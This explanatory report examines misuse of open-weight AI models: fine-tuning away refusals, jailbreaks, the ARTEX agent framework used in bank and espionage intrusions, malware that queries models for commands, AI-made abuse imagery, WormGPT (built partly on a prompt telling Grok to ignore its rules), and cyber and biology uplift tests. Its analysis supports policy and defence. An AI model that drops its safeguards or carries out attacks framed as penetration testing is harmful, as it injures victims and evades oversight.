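# Criminal and catastrophic misuse of open AI models, and the case for lighter rules below a power threshold

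## What are open-weight models, and what trade-off is proposed?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own computers, study it, change it and pass it on. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and users reach it only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anthropic's Claude is closed. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and the GLM models from the Chinese company Z.AI are open-weight. OpenAI's main products are closed, but it published two open-weight models in August 2025.

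Nobody can take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Some people fear that criminals will use open-weight models, or that a strong enough one could help someone kill on a large scale. Others see these models as the main check on a handful of powerful AI companies. One proposed compromise would police harmful use, require safety testing of the most powerful models, and leave smaller open developers largely alone.

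### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model converts text into numbers, performs a long series of calculations on them, and converts the result back into text. The weights are the values that determine how those calculations turn out. They start out random, and during training a computer works through an enormous number of examples, adjusting the weights a little at a time until the model's output comes close to what the developer wants. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the resulting file costs almost nothing.

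People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates how much the developer has shared. Most developers keep the training data and much of the code private, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without them. The weights matter most for misuse, because they are what a person needs to repurpose the model. License terms do little to stop misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models although Meta's license forbade it.

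Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, or speakers of a language that big companies neglect might adapt one to it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied open models for the White House. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), stressed that fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. This is also true of fine-tuning for harmful purposes.

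A safeguard is any measure against misuse. Some safeguards are part of the service around the model, such as a classifier, a second program that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. Others are built into the weights. The most common of these is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals until it declines similar requests by itself. A downloaded copy therefore still refuses, but anyone who has the file can remove the refusals with further training. According to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 overview from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a few dozen training examples can, within minutes, undo even methods designed to resist tampering. Someone can also weaken a model's refusals without noticing by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

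### What a developer gives up at release

Suppose a fraudster opens an account with a closed service and asks for hundreds of messages that impersonate a bank. The company keeps logs, so it can spot the pattern. A classifier may block some requests. Staff can close the account, work out which wording got past the classifier, and correct it for every user at once. If the model proved too dangerous, the company could switch it off.

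These controls can be bypassed. People share "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and NTIA noted that customers can sometimes weaken a closed model's safeguards through the developer's fine-tuning service. But the developer has further chances to notice the misuse and respond.

Now suppose the fraudster downloads an open model and runs it on a private machine. The developer has no account to close and no log to read, and the only filter is one the fraudster chooses to install. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists the measures that depend on controlling access and concludes that release ends them permanently. The table covers these measures and those built into the model.

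| Measure | While the model is closed | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The developer logs requests and looks for patterns of abuse | Lost: the developer cannot see what other people's copies do |
| Filter requests and answers | Classifiers screen both, and users cannot switch them off | Optional: the developer can supply a filter, but whoever runs the model can remove it |
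| Choose users and ban accounts | The developer can vet customers and shut out abusers | Lost: anyone can obtain a copy |
| Update | A correction reaches every user at once | Weak: the developer can publish a safer version, but old copies keep working |
| Withdraw | The developer switches the model off | Lost: taking down the download slows the spread but recalls nothing |
| Label AI-made content | The service can add a watermark or other marker | Weak: users can strip the marker or run the model without it |
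| Train the model to refuse | Works alongside the other measures | Survives until someone fine-tunes it away |
| Keep dangerous material out of the training data | Limits what the model knows | Survives best, though a user can still feed in missing information |

Hosts such as Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, can and do delete models, which deters casual users but doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. The French developer Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could remove it.

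The loss of control is less complete in practice than the table suggests, at least for the largest models. These models need expensive hardware, so many users rent access from a cloud company that has its own accounts and logs. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect misuse of the biggest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But they warn that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result, which people without that skill can then download.

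Developers can also release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues, who work at Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI, describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then a wider group gained access through Z.AI's own service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives the developer time to find problems while it can still act on them. Publishing the weights can be delayed but not reversed, so that step deserves the most evidence.

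### Why people want open models

Open models can protect privacy, because a hospital or bank can run one on its own premises without sending records to an outside company. They can also be much cheaper. When AISI compared models on hacking exercises that both solved every time, Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Attackers benefit from the lower price too. Researchers want the weights because some questions require looking inside a model. Much of what is known about how shallow refusal training is, for instance, comes from studying open weights directly. And a business that builds on a downloaded copy need not worry that its supplier will change the model, raise the price or retire it.

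Competition and independence drive much of the political support for open weights. NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also signed by Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face and others, argues that open weights keep the gains from AI from being concentrated in a few hands. It concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. Many of the signatories have money at stake. NVIDIA, for example, sells the chips that run the models. The Next Web reported that nearly 200 US start-ups, worried in July 2026 that Washington might block Chinese open models, asked for targeted safeguards rather than a broad ban.

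The economic value of these benefits is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open models and had to reason from the record of open-source software. Still, the basic case for open models has support from Anthropic, which has strong commercial reasons to resist it. In a July 2026 statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The dispute is over the condition that the models lack dangerous capabilities.

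### Criminal harm and catastrophic harm

Worry about open models mixes two problems, criminal harm and catastrophic harm. Criminal harm means offenses such as fraud, extortion, fake sexual images and break-ins to computer systems. These offenses have many victims, usually harmed one at a time. A modest model is often enough to help commit them, because writing a convincing fake message from a bank doesn't require advanced scientific ability.

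Catastrophic harm is rare and very large. The usual examples are an engineered pandemic and a cyberattack that disables essential services. People fear strong models here because they might supply expertise that an attacker lacks. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

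Criminal and catastrophic misuse call for different remedies. After a fraud, police can investigate, a court can punish the offender, and the victim may recover some money. The prospect of punishment may also deter other offenders. After a pandemic, punishment comes far too late, so nearly all the work has to happen beforehand. Cyberattacks can be either criminal or catastrophic, because the skill that lets a gang break into a small firm may also let it break into a power company. Thousands of ordinary thefts can also add up to a billion dollars without any one of them looking like a catastrophe.

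### The three parts of the trade-off

Under the proposal, the law would target harmful uses of AI, whatever model the offender used. Developers of models above a power threshold would have to test them for dangerous abilities before release. Developers below the threshold would have light duties or none. Lawmakers could set the threshold by measured ability, company size, or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model).

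The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, is the best-known advocate of controlling how models are used. It argues that the direct way to reduce fraud is to prohibit it and prosecute the people who commit it, and calls it "a bank shot" to ask everyone who builds a general tool to assess how a fraudster might use it. This makes good sense for crimes that leave a complainant and a trail, but less where nobody can identify the offender, and running an open model privately removes one of the trails investigators could follow. a16z does not rely on punishment alone, since its roadmap for federal law lists protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks separately from punishing harmful use.

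To address that second problem, Anthropic wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (that a model might act against its developers' intentions). Amodei worries that attackers will have a strong advantage in biology, for example, because they might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defenders need years to develop and distribute a countermeasure. The signatories of the NVIDIA letter are more hopeful about defense, arguing that broad access lets many more people find and fix weaknesses. Both could be right in different fields, since a software company can sometimes ship a patch in days but nobody can vaccinate a country that fast. Amodei wants to use tests to settle the matter case by case. That is reasonable, but testing a model can only partly show how well the world would cope with it.

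Even people who agree on testing disagree about where the line should fall for open models. Amodei would put open and closed models through the same tests and rely on the results to reveal any extra danger. Tse and colleagues would have open models trigger concern at a lower level of ability. They reason that a closed developer can count on its filters and monitoring, while an open developer has to judge its model by the worst that a skilled person could do with it after removing the safeguards. They also prefer a sliding scale to a single line. A release that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring; one that matches them would get a standard evaluation; and one well below them would get only a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community. The scale is based on marginal risk, which is the risk that an open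 release adds to what closed models and existing tools already create.

The case for light duties on less powerful models is mostly about cost and proportion. Audits and impact assessments take money and staff time, and a16z argues that start-ups, unlike their larger rivals, can spare neither. The firm invests in start-ups, so it would gain from an exemption. Amodei speaks favorably of industry proposals that would fully exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities, even though his company competes with open developers. Open models also vary so much in size that a rule suited to the largest would make no sense for the smallest. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that some were about 400 times larger than others.

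The parts of the proposal depend heavily on one another. Most criminals need only modest models, which fall below the threshold, so the exemption leaves control of use as the only real protection against ordinary crime. That control has to work where the developer can no longer see who is using the model. Protection against catastrophe depends on the threshold catching every model that could contribute to one. If a small or cheap model turned out to be dangerous, it would still be exempt.

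### Three invented developers

Three imaginary developers will help to show how the proposal works in particular cases.

The first is a university group that trains a small model from scratch for a language with few speakers and publishes the weights, data and code so that others can check the work. It has a research grant, a few doctoral students and no legal department. The model writes passable text but is far behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. Under the proposal, the group would face few or no requirements, though a scammer who speaks the language might find the model useful.

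The second is a start-up with a dozen employees. It downloads another company's strong open model, fine-tunes it to handle insurance claims, and publishes the modified weights to attract customers. The start-up is tiny by company size or by the computing power it has used, but the model it distributes is nearly as capable as the original, and the fine-tuning may have weakened the model's refusals without anyone at the company checking.

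The third is a large laboratory that plans to release the weights of a near-frontier model. It has the resources for the sort of preparation that Thinking Machines Lab, a US developer, did before releasing its Inkling models in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests so that it could measure what they could do without refusals. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models, partly because Inkling was not at the frontier. That reason applies less to the imaginary laboratory, whose model would fall above almost any threshold. If the laboratory's tests miss something, it cannot take the model back after release.

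## How do criminals use freely available models?

Criminals use open models to break into computer systems and to make sexual images of children and non-consenting adults. They probably also use them for fraud, though the evidence is thin. Investigators can identify the model used in several break-ins, mostly because the attackers left their files exposed on the internet. Analysts can count the sexual images and the tools for making them, but they can seldom tell which tool made which image.

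### Break-ins carried out by AI agents

Much of the recent evidence on hacking concerns ARTEX, a program that a Chinese developer published on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The developer said it was for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The user types a goal in plain language, which ARTEX passes to a language model. A team of AI agents then maps the target, looks for weak points, tries them, and uses any passwords it finds to go further. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued on 13 November, some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

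ARTEX's code is open, but it doesn't include a model, so whoever installs it has to connect one. It works with Claude and GPT as well as with open models. Installations that attackers control mostly use DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, their low cost, and their lack of visible resistance when a user presents an attack as a penetration test.

In the best-described criminal case, an attacker broke into South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026 and took personal information on about 67,000 people. The US security company CrowdStrike traced the activity to two servers and studied the files. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash and, to a lesser extent, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's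 coding tool. The attacker also asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data, which suggests a financial motive.

In another session, the attacker asked for a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher who had studied in Guangdong. The résumé may describe the attacker, but it could also be for a friend or made up, and CrowdStrike had not confirmed anyone's identity. CrowdStrike judged with only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese, based on the prompts and the choice of ARTEX. The prompts are stronger evidence because anyone can download ARTEX.

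A second case looks like espionage. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) summarizes CrowdStrike's findings on a group it calls Vapor Panda, which targeted more than 200 organizations. One server directed attacks on organizations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, and the group got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. CrowdStrike learned this from the server, which intermittently exposed its contents, including transcripts of the agents at work. Transcripts are unusually direct evidence, but CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and the published accounts cite no confirmation from a government or a victim.

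The accounts of the two cases do not establish that either attacker ran a downloaded copy of a model, although DeepSeek and Z.AI, the maker of GLM, are known for publishing their weights. The FBI describes ARTEX as connecting to outside providers of models, and an attacker can rent DeepSeek from DeepSeek itself or from a cloud company. The provider would then hold a log and could close the account. Some attackers evidently find hosted models convenient enough to steal access to them, even when free weights are available. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports Amazon's finding that groups used ARTEX to steal login keys for AI services, then used those keys to run the models that searched for more keys.

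Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as explaining that hacking frameworks had become widely available and attackers were combining them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit online access to models, which can include closed ones. The NCSC did not separate attacks using open models from those using resellers, so its report is evidence that open models contribute to the rise, but not of how much.

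The agency also published no count of attacks. Three weeks earlier, at the launch of its annual review, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of software flaws AI was uncovering, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The two statements are compatible because attacks that use AI can become much more common while partly replacing attacks people would have carried out by hand.

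The NCSC says the frameworks are fast, thorough, persistent and inexpensive to run. It also says that the weaknesses they exploit are all familiar, that a typical attacker could already get the tools the agents use, and that good basic security would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. The FBI goes further and says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex operations against many targets. If that is right, open models and free frameworks are adding new attackers as well as speeding up existing ones. This is plausible, but the two best-described cases do not show it, because Vapor Panda is an established group and the South Korean attacker may have had security training, if the résumé was genuine.

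The frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, which helps defenders notice them. The FBI also records cases where ordinary security software stopped the agents from spreading to a victim's most important servers.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to agent-based attacks in general. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. An executive order directs agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests. Skinner adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated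 AI tools, again without a figure. The warning is good evidence that such attacks are happening across many sectors, but weak evidence about open models in particular.

### Malware with a model inside the loop

In the ARTEX cases, a person gives an AI system a goal and the system attacks. Two malicious programs discovered in 2025 instead queried a model for instructions while they ran.

In July 2025, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported that attackers had sent Ukrainian officials emails that appeared to come from a ministry and carried malware it called LAMEHUG. Malware normally contains the commands it will run, but LAMEHUG contained descriptions of tasks, which it sent to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model turned the descriptions into Windows commands for listing details of the computer and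 gathering documents. LAMEHUG ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers.

CERT-UA could identify the model because the program contained its name and the prompts. The agency tied the operation, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, so this too was probably espionage. Although the model was open, LAMEHUG used a copy on Hugging Face's servers rather than a private one, so the company could have cut off access.

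The model's contribution was small, since any competent programmer could have written those commands in advance. Generating them fresh may make them harder for antivirus software to recognize, because they vary from one infection to the next. But the malware stops working properly if it can't reach the model.

The second discovery, PromptLock, was a research project rather than a criminal's tool. Researchers at New York University built it to study AI-powered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment). While testing it, they uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. The Slovak security company ESET found it there in August 2025 and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, while noting signs that it was a prototype. The researchers then recognized it as theirs. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's two open-weight models,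 through Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware. The model wrote small scripts that searched the victim's files, copied them and encrypted them.

PromptLock had no known victims, but it showed that a model small enough to run on private hardware could direct the main stages of a ransomware attack. The NYU team estimated that a full run would cost about 70 cents with a commercial model, a fee an attacker could avoid by using an open one. People who cite PromptLock as ransomware "in the wild" are repeating an early headline that was later corrected.

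### Sexual images of children and of real adults

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and helps remove child sexual abuse material, has the most careful counts of AI-made abuse imagery. In 2023 it found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. The IWF also identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, and it placed about 65 percent of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under UK law.

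These figures are minimums, because analysts see only the places they search and AI-made pictures become harder to identify as they improve. But the growth in video is far too large for better searching alone to explain, and it coincides with rapid improvement in video generators.

The counts don't show which models made the material, so the evidence linking it to open models comes mainly from what offenders tell each other. In its 2023 report, the IWF described forum users exchanging advice on open image generators and fine-tuning them on pictures of known victims, so that new abuse images of the same children keep appearing. It stressed that an offender can download everything needed and then work offline, where no company can detect the activity.

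Court cases sometimes reveal which model an offender used. In May 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with producing, distributing and possessing AI-generated obscene images of minors and sending some to a 15-year-old boy. They alleged that he made them with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, by typing descriptions of what he wanted. Investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his laptop, many of them sexual images of children. Police found the man because Instagram reported the account he used to send the images, and they learned about Stable Diffusion only after they had the laptop. An offender who made similar images and never shared them would probably have escaped notice.

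People also use open models to make sexual deepfakes of adults. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined the descriptions attached to models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site devoted to image generators. It found almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict specific real people, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96 percent of the variants depicted women, from international celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

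Most people could make such a variant. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes little computing power. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on file. Training can take about 15 minutes with as few as 20 photographs of a person and a powerful home computer. Anyone who adds the file to the base model can then generate images of that person in any scene they can describe.

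The download figure does not measure how many abusive images were made, because one download can produce no images or thousands, and someone can use a celebrity variant for a joke or a film poster. But innocent use does not easily explain the skew toward women, and many of the descriptions indicated that the variant was for sexual images. The figures also predate Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people, so they do not describe the present market.

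Many people who make fake nudes upload a photograph to a "nudify" site instead of running a model themselves. In *A Revealing Picture*, the research company Graphika (2023) counted 24 million visitors to 34 such services in one month and attributed the industry's growth mainly to better and more accessible open image models. That explanation is reasonable because mainstream closed services try to block nudity and open models are cheap to adapt. However, it remains an inference because the sites rarely disclose which models they run.

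### Fraud, where few cases name a model

Open models should be well suited to fraud, since even a small one can write convincing messages without a company monitoring its use. But investigators have identified an open model in very few cases, and the clearest of these involve tools for sale to criminals rather than a fraud with a known victim.

The best-known example is WormGPT, a chatbot that its author advertised on a hacking forum in 2023 as free of ethical limits. The author said it was based on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021. Researchers from the security company SlashNext gained access, asked it for an email that would pressure an employee into paying a fake invoice, and found the result persuasive. The test showed that the tool could help with a common and expensive type of fraud, but SlashNext did not report any customer using it to steal money.

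Later sellers reused the WormGPT name. In 2025 Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold under it and extracted their hidden instructions. One was xAI's Grok with a prompt telling it to ignore its rules, and the other was based on Mistral's open Mixtral model. Tools that criminals buy as uncensored AI may therefore be ordinary models sold under another name, and some of those models are closed.

Reports of large frauds usually don't identify the model used. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with people who appeared to be senior colleagues. Police said the fraudsters had built the fakes from public footage, but public accounts don't name the software. According to Greig, Amazon's investigation of ARTEX describes a campaign that fed live deepfakes into the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges, but doesn't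 name the model that produced the faces.

The lack of identified cases is weak evidence about how often fraudsters use open models. Suppose a scammer uses the imaginary university group's small model to write text messages in its neglected language. The victim receives a message and later finds that money is missing. The police trace the money, but they have no reason to ask what wrote the message unless they seize the scammer's computer.

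### Why nobody knows how common it is

The developer of a closed model may notice criminal use and publish a report, but no developer can do this for private copies of an open model. Public case files therefore overrepresent closed and hosted models, as well as careless criminals. The table shows how investigators identified the model in the cases above.

| Case | Model | Where it ran | What gave it away |
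|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks, 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek v4.1-flash | Not established | Files on the attacker's servers |
| Vapor Panda espionage, 2026 | DeepSeek and another commercial model | Not established | Agent transcripts on an exposed server |
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Hugging Face's servers | Prompts inside the malware |
| PromptLock, 2025 (university prototype) | gpt-oss-20b | Private hardware | Prompts inside the program |
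| Wisconsin images case, 2024 (charges) | Stable Diffusion | The defendant's own computer, prosecutors allege | A platform's report, then the laptop |
| WormGPT variant, 2025 | Mixtral | The seller's service | Researchers questioned the chatbot |

None of these identifications relied only on evidence from the victim's side. Traces on a victim's network can suggest that software was making the decisions. In its December warning, the FBI tells defenders to look for sudden bursts of traffic, accounts created within seconds, and the word "artex" in the label that a program sends to a website. These signs point to automation or a framework, but they don't show whether the model was open or closed, because the same framework can run on either. Attackers can also change the label, and some use words such as "authorized" to pass for legitimate testers.

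Counting installations of a tool doesn't reliably measure criminal use either. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, 1,608 of them live and open to the public. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 exposed control panels, counted by internet address, most of which first appeared after the developer removed the code from GitHub. But ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that security researchers and professional testers run ARTEX too. In a smaller scan, TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports over 1,400 exposed copies, at least a tenth of which appeared alongside other malicious tools. None of these scans include installations on private networks. For comparison, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency had confirmed five attacks involving AI agents.

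Official statistics can overstate how much abuse material criminals generate with AI. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than a million reports of AI-related abuse material in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found the material while checking data for training its models. Those reports were about existing images, not new ones generated by criminals.

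### What is documented, inferred and feared

The strongest evidence concerns images. Thousands of illegal AI-generated pictures and videos exist. Tens of thousands of model variants depicting real people were free to download, and the open models they are built on run on equipment that many households own. It is also well documented that hackers have used DeepSeek and Qwen models in intrusions against real victims. These intrusions differ from earlier ones in their speed and scale.

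Open weights themselves, rather than cheap hosted access, may be driving the rise in cyberattacks, but this is an inference. Low prices and the lack of refusals plainly attract attackers, but a lax hosted service could offer both. The claim that unskilled people are now succeeding at complex intrusions rests mostly on the FBI's general judgment. Widespread use of open models for fraud is a sensible guess based on how well they suit the work, but the evidence supports little more than that.

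The largest harms that people fear have not been confirmed. Microsoft 365, US air traffic and several banks suffered outages within days of the FBI's ARTEX alert in November, but Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence linked them to ARTEX. None of the cases here involved mass casualties, though how criminals have used models so far is a poor guide to what a stronger model could do for someone who wanted to cause them.

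## Could a freely available model help cause a catastrophe?

In a simulation, an open model can now attack a small, weakly defended company network from start to finish, though the strongest closed models do so far more reliably. Such an attack is still well short of disabling a country's power supply. In biology, AI models help novices answer difficult questions about viruses, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear improvement in their ability to complete the practical work. That trial used models from mid-2025, and both open and closed models have improved a lot since.

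### Large cyberattacks

Hackers have already caused more than $1 billion of damage without AI. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that entered Ukrainian companies through an update to their accounting software and then copied itself from machine to machine. It spread far beyond Ukraine and disrupted a global shipping line, a drug manufacturer and some hospitals. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. One of the techniques NotPetya used to spread came from hacking tools that someone had stolen from the US National Security Agency and published. Attacks on this scale are rare, probably in part because few people can write such tools. A model that could find new flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks would give more people that ability.

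AISI measures how far open models trail by finding a closed model that performs about as well and comparing the release dates. Its July 2026 comparison covered GLM-5.2, then the best open model at hacking, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The first part had 70 short tasks that tested particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. A technical person who knew little about security could do 18 of them, while eight would normally take someone with at least ten years' experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

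A real attacker has to combine such skills over many hours, so AISI also tests models on simulated networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not a frontier model even when it was new. From the tasks and simulations together, AISI estimated open models' lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

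AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few of them and cannot tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stopped making progress. It may have lacked a hacking skill, or it may have lost track of a long plan. An attacker might be able to fix the second problem with better supporting software. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. V4-Pro refused a few of the short tasks, but not consistently enough to interfere with the tests.

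Low cost partly makes up for lower ability. AISI estimated that a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could try about 70 targets with V4-Pro and hope that a few were badly defended.

Later in July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a stronger model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed all the steps, the best of them in seven of ten attempts.

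K3 was much weaker at turning software flaws into attacks. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser and records how far the model gets toward exploiting each one. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 achieved it for none. This is the assessment's most reassuring result about the risk of another NotPetya. But Google defends Chrome unusually well, so K3 might do better against software that a hospital hasn't updated in years.

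For these comparisons, the agencies switched off the safeguards around the US closed models, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between what criminals can get from open and closed models may therefore be smaller than the gap in raw ability.

The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one. It has no defenders or defensive software, models are not penalized for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the goal. The attacker also starts inside the network. The agencies conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems by itself once someone directs it to and gives it access. Many real networks fit that description, as the ARTEX intrusions suggest, but the simulation stops before the harm that would make an attack catastrophic. To black out a city, for example,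 an attacker would also have to understand the equipment that runs that particular grid and keep engineers from quickly restoring power.

Two later estimates of the lag differ. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from scores on more general benchmarks that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch's figure is the better estimate of the lag in hacking ability, since a model can do well on general tests and still be weak at a particular part of an attack, as K3 was.

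A lag in months can also mislead because ability doesn't grow at a steady rate. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. A lag of four to seven months would have meant open models of that strength between August and November. But AISI had matched the open models with closed ones from before the jump, and it warned that its results did not predict whether open developers could repeat the jump. The lag still gives defenders some time to fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers can download similar ones.

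### Biological weapons and the gap between knowledge and skill

Written instructions leave out much of what a biologist knows. For example, people learn to recognize an unhealthy cell culture by looking at many cultures, usually beside someone who can explain what went wrong. Researchers call this tacit knowledge. It matters for biological weapons because an attacker would have to complete many practical stages, from acquiring materials to spreading the agent, and a mistake at any of them could end the project or infect the attacker. Language models learn mostly from text, so they probably help more with the written part of the work than with the manual part.

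Two trials from February 2026, one done on computers and one in a laboratory, largely fit that expectation. Both measured uplift, or how much more a person can do with a model than with only the other tools available.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of hard problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific or technical background alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each, either with models or with only the internet. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

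The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts attempted. The experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean the novices had become experts. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests people could gain more as they learn to use models better. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

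The laboratory trial addressed whether a novice could use an AI model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. This was still unclear in early 2025, although OpenAI's o3 was by then outscoring 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's organizers for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to leading closed models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without a teacher or written protocols. Their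 tasks, which used a harmless virus common in gene therapy, stood in for the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

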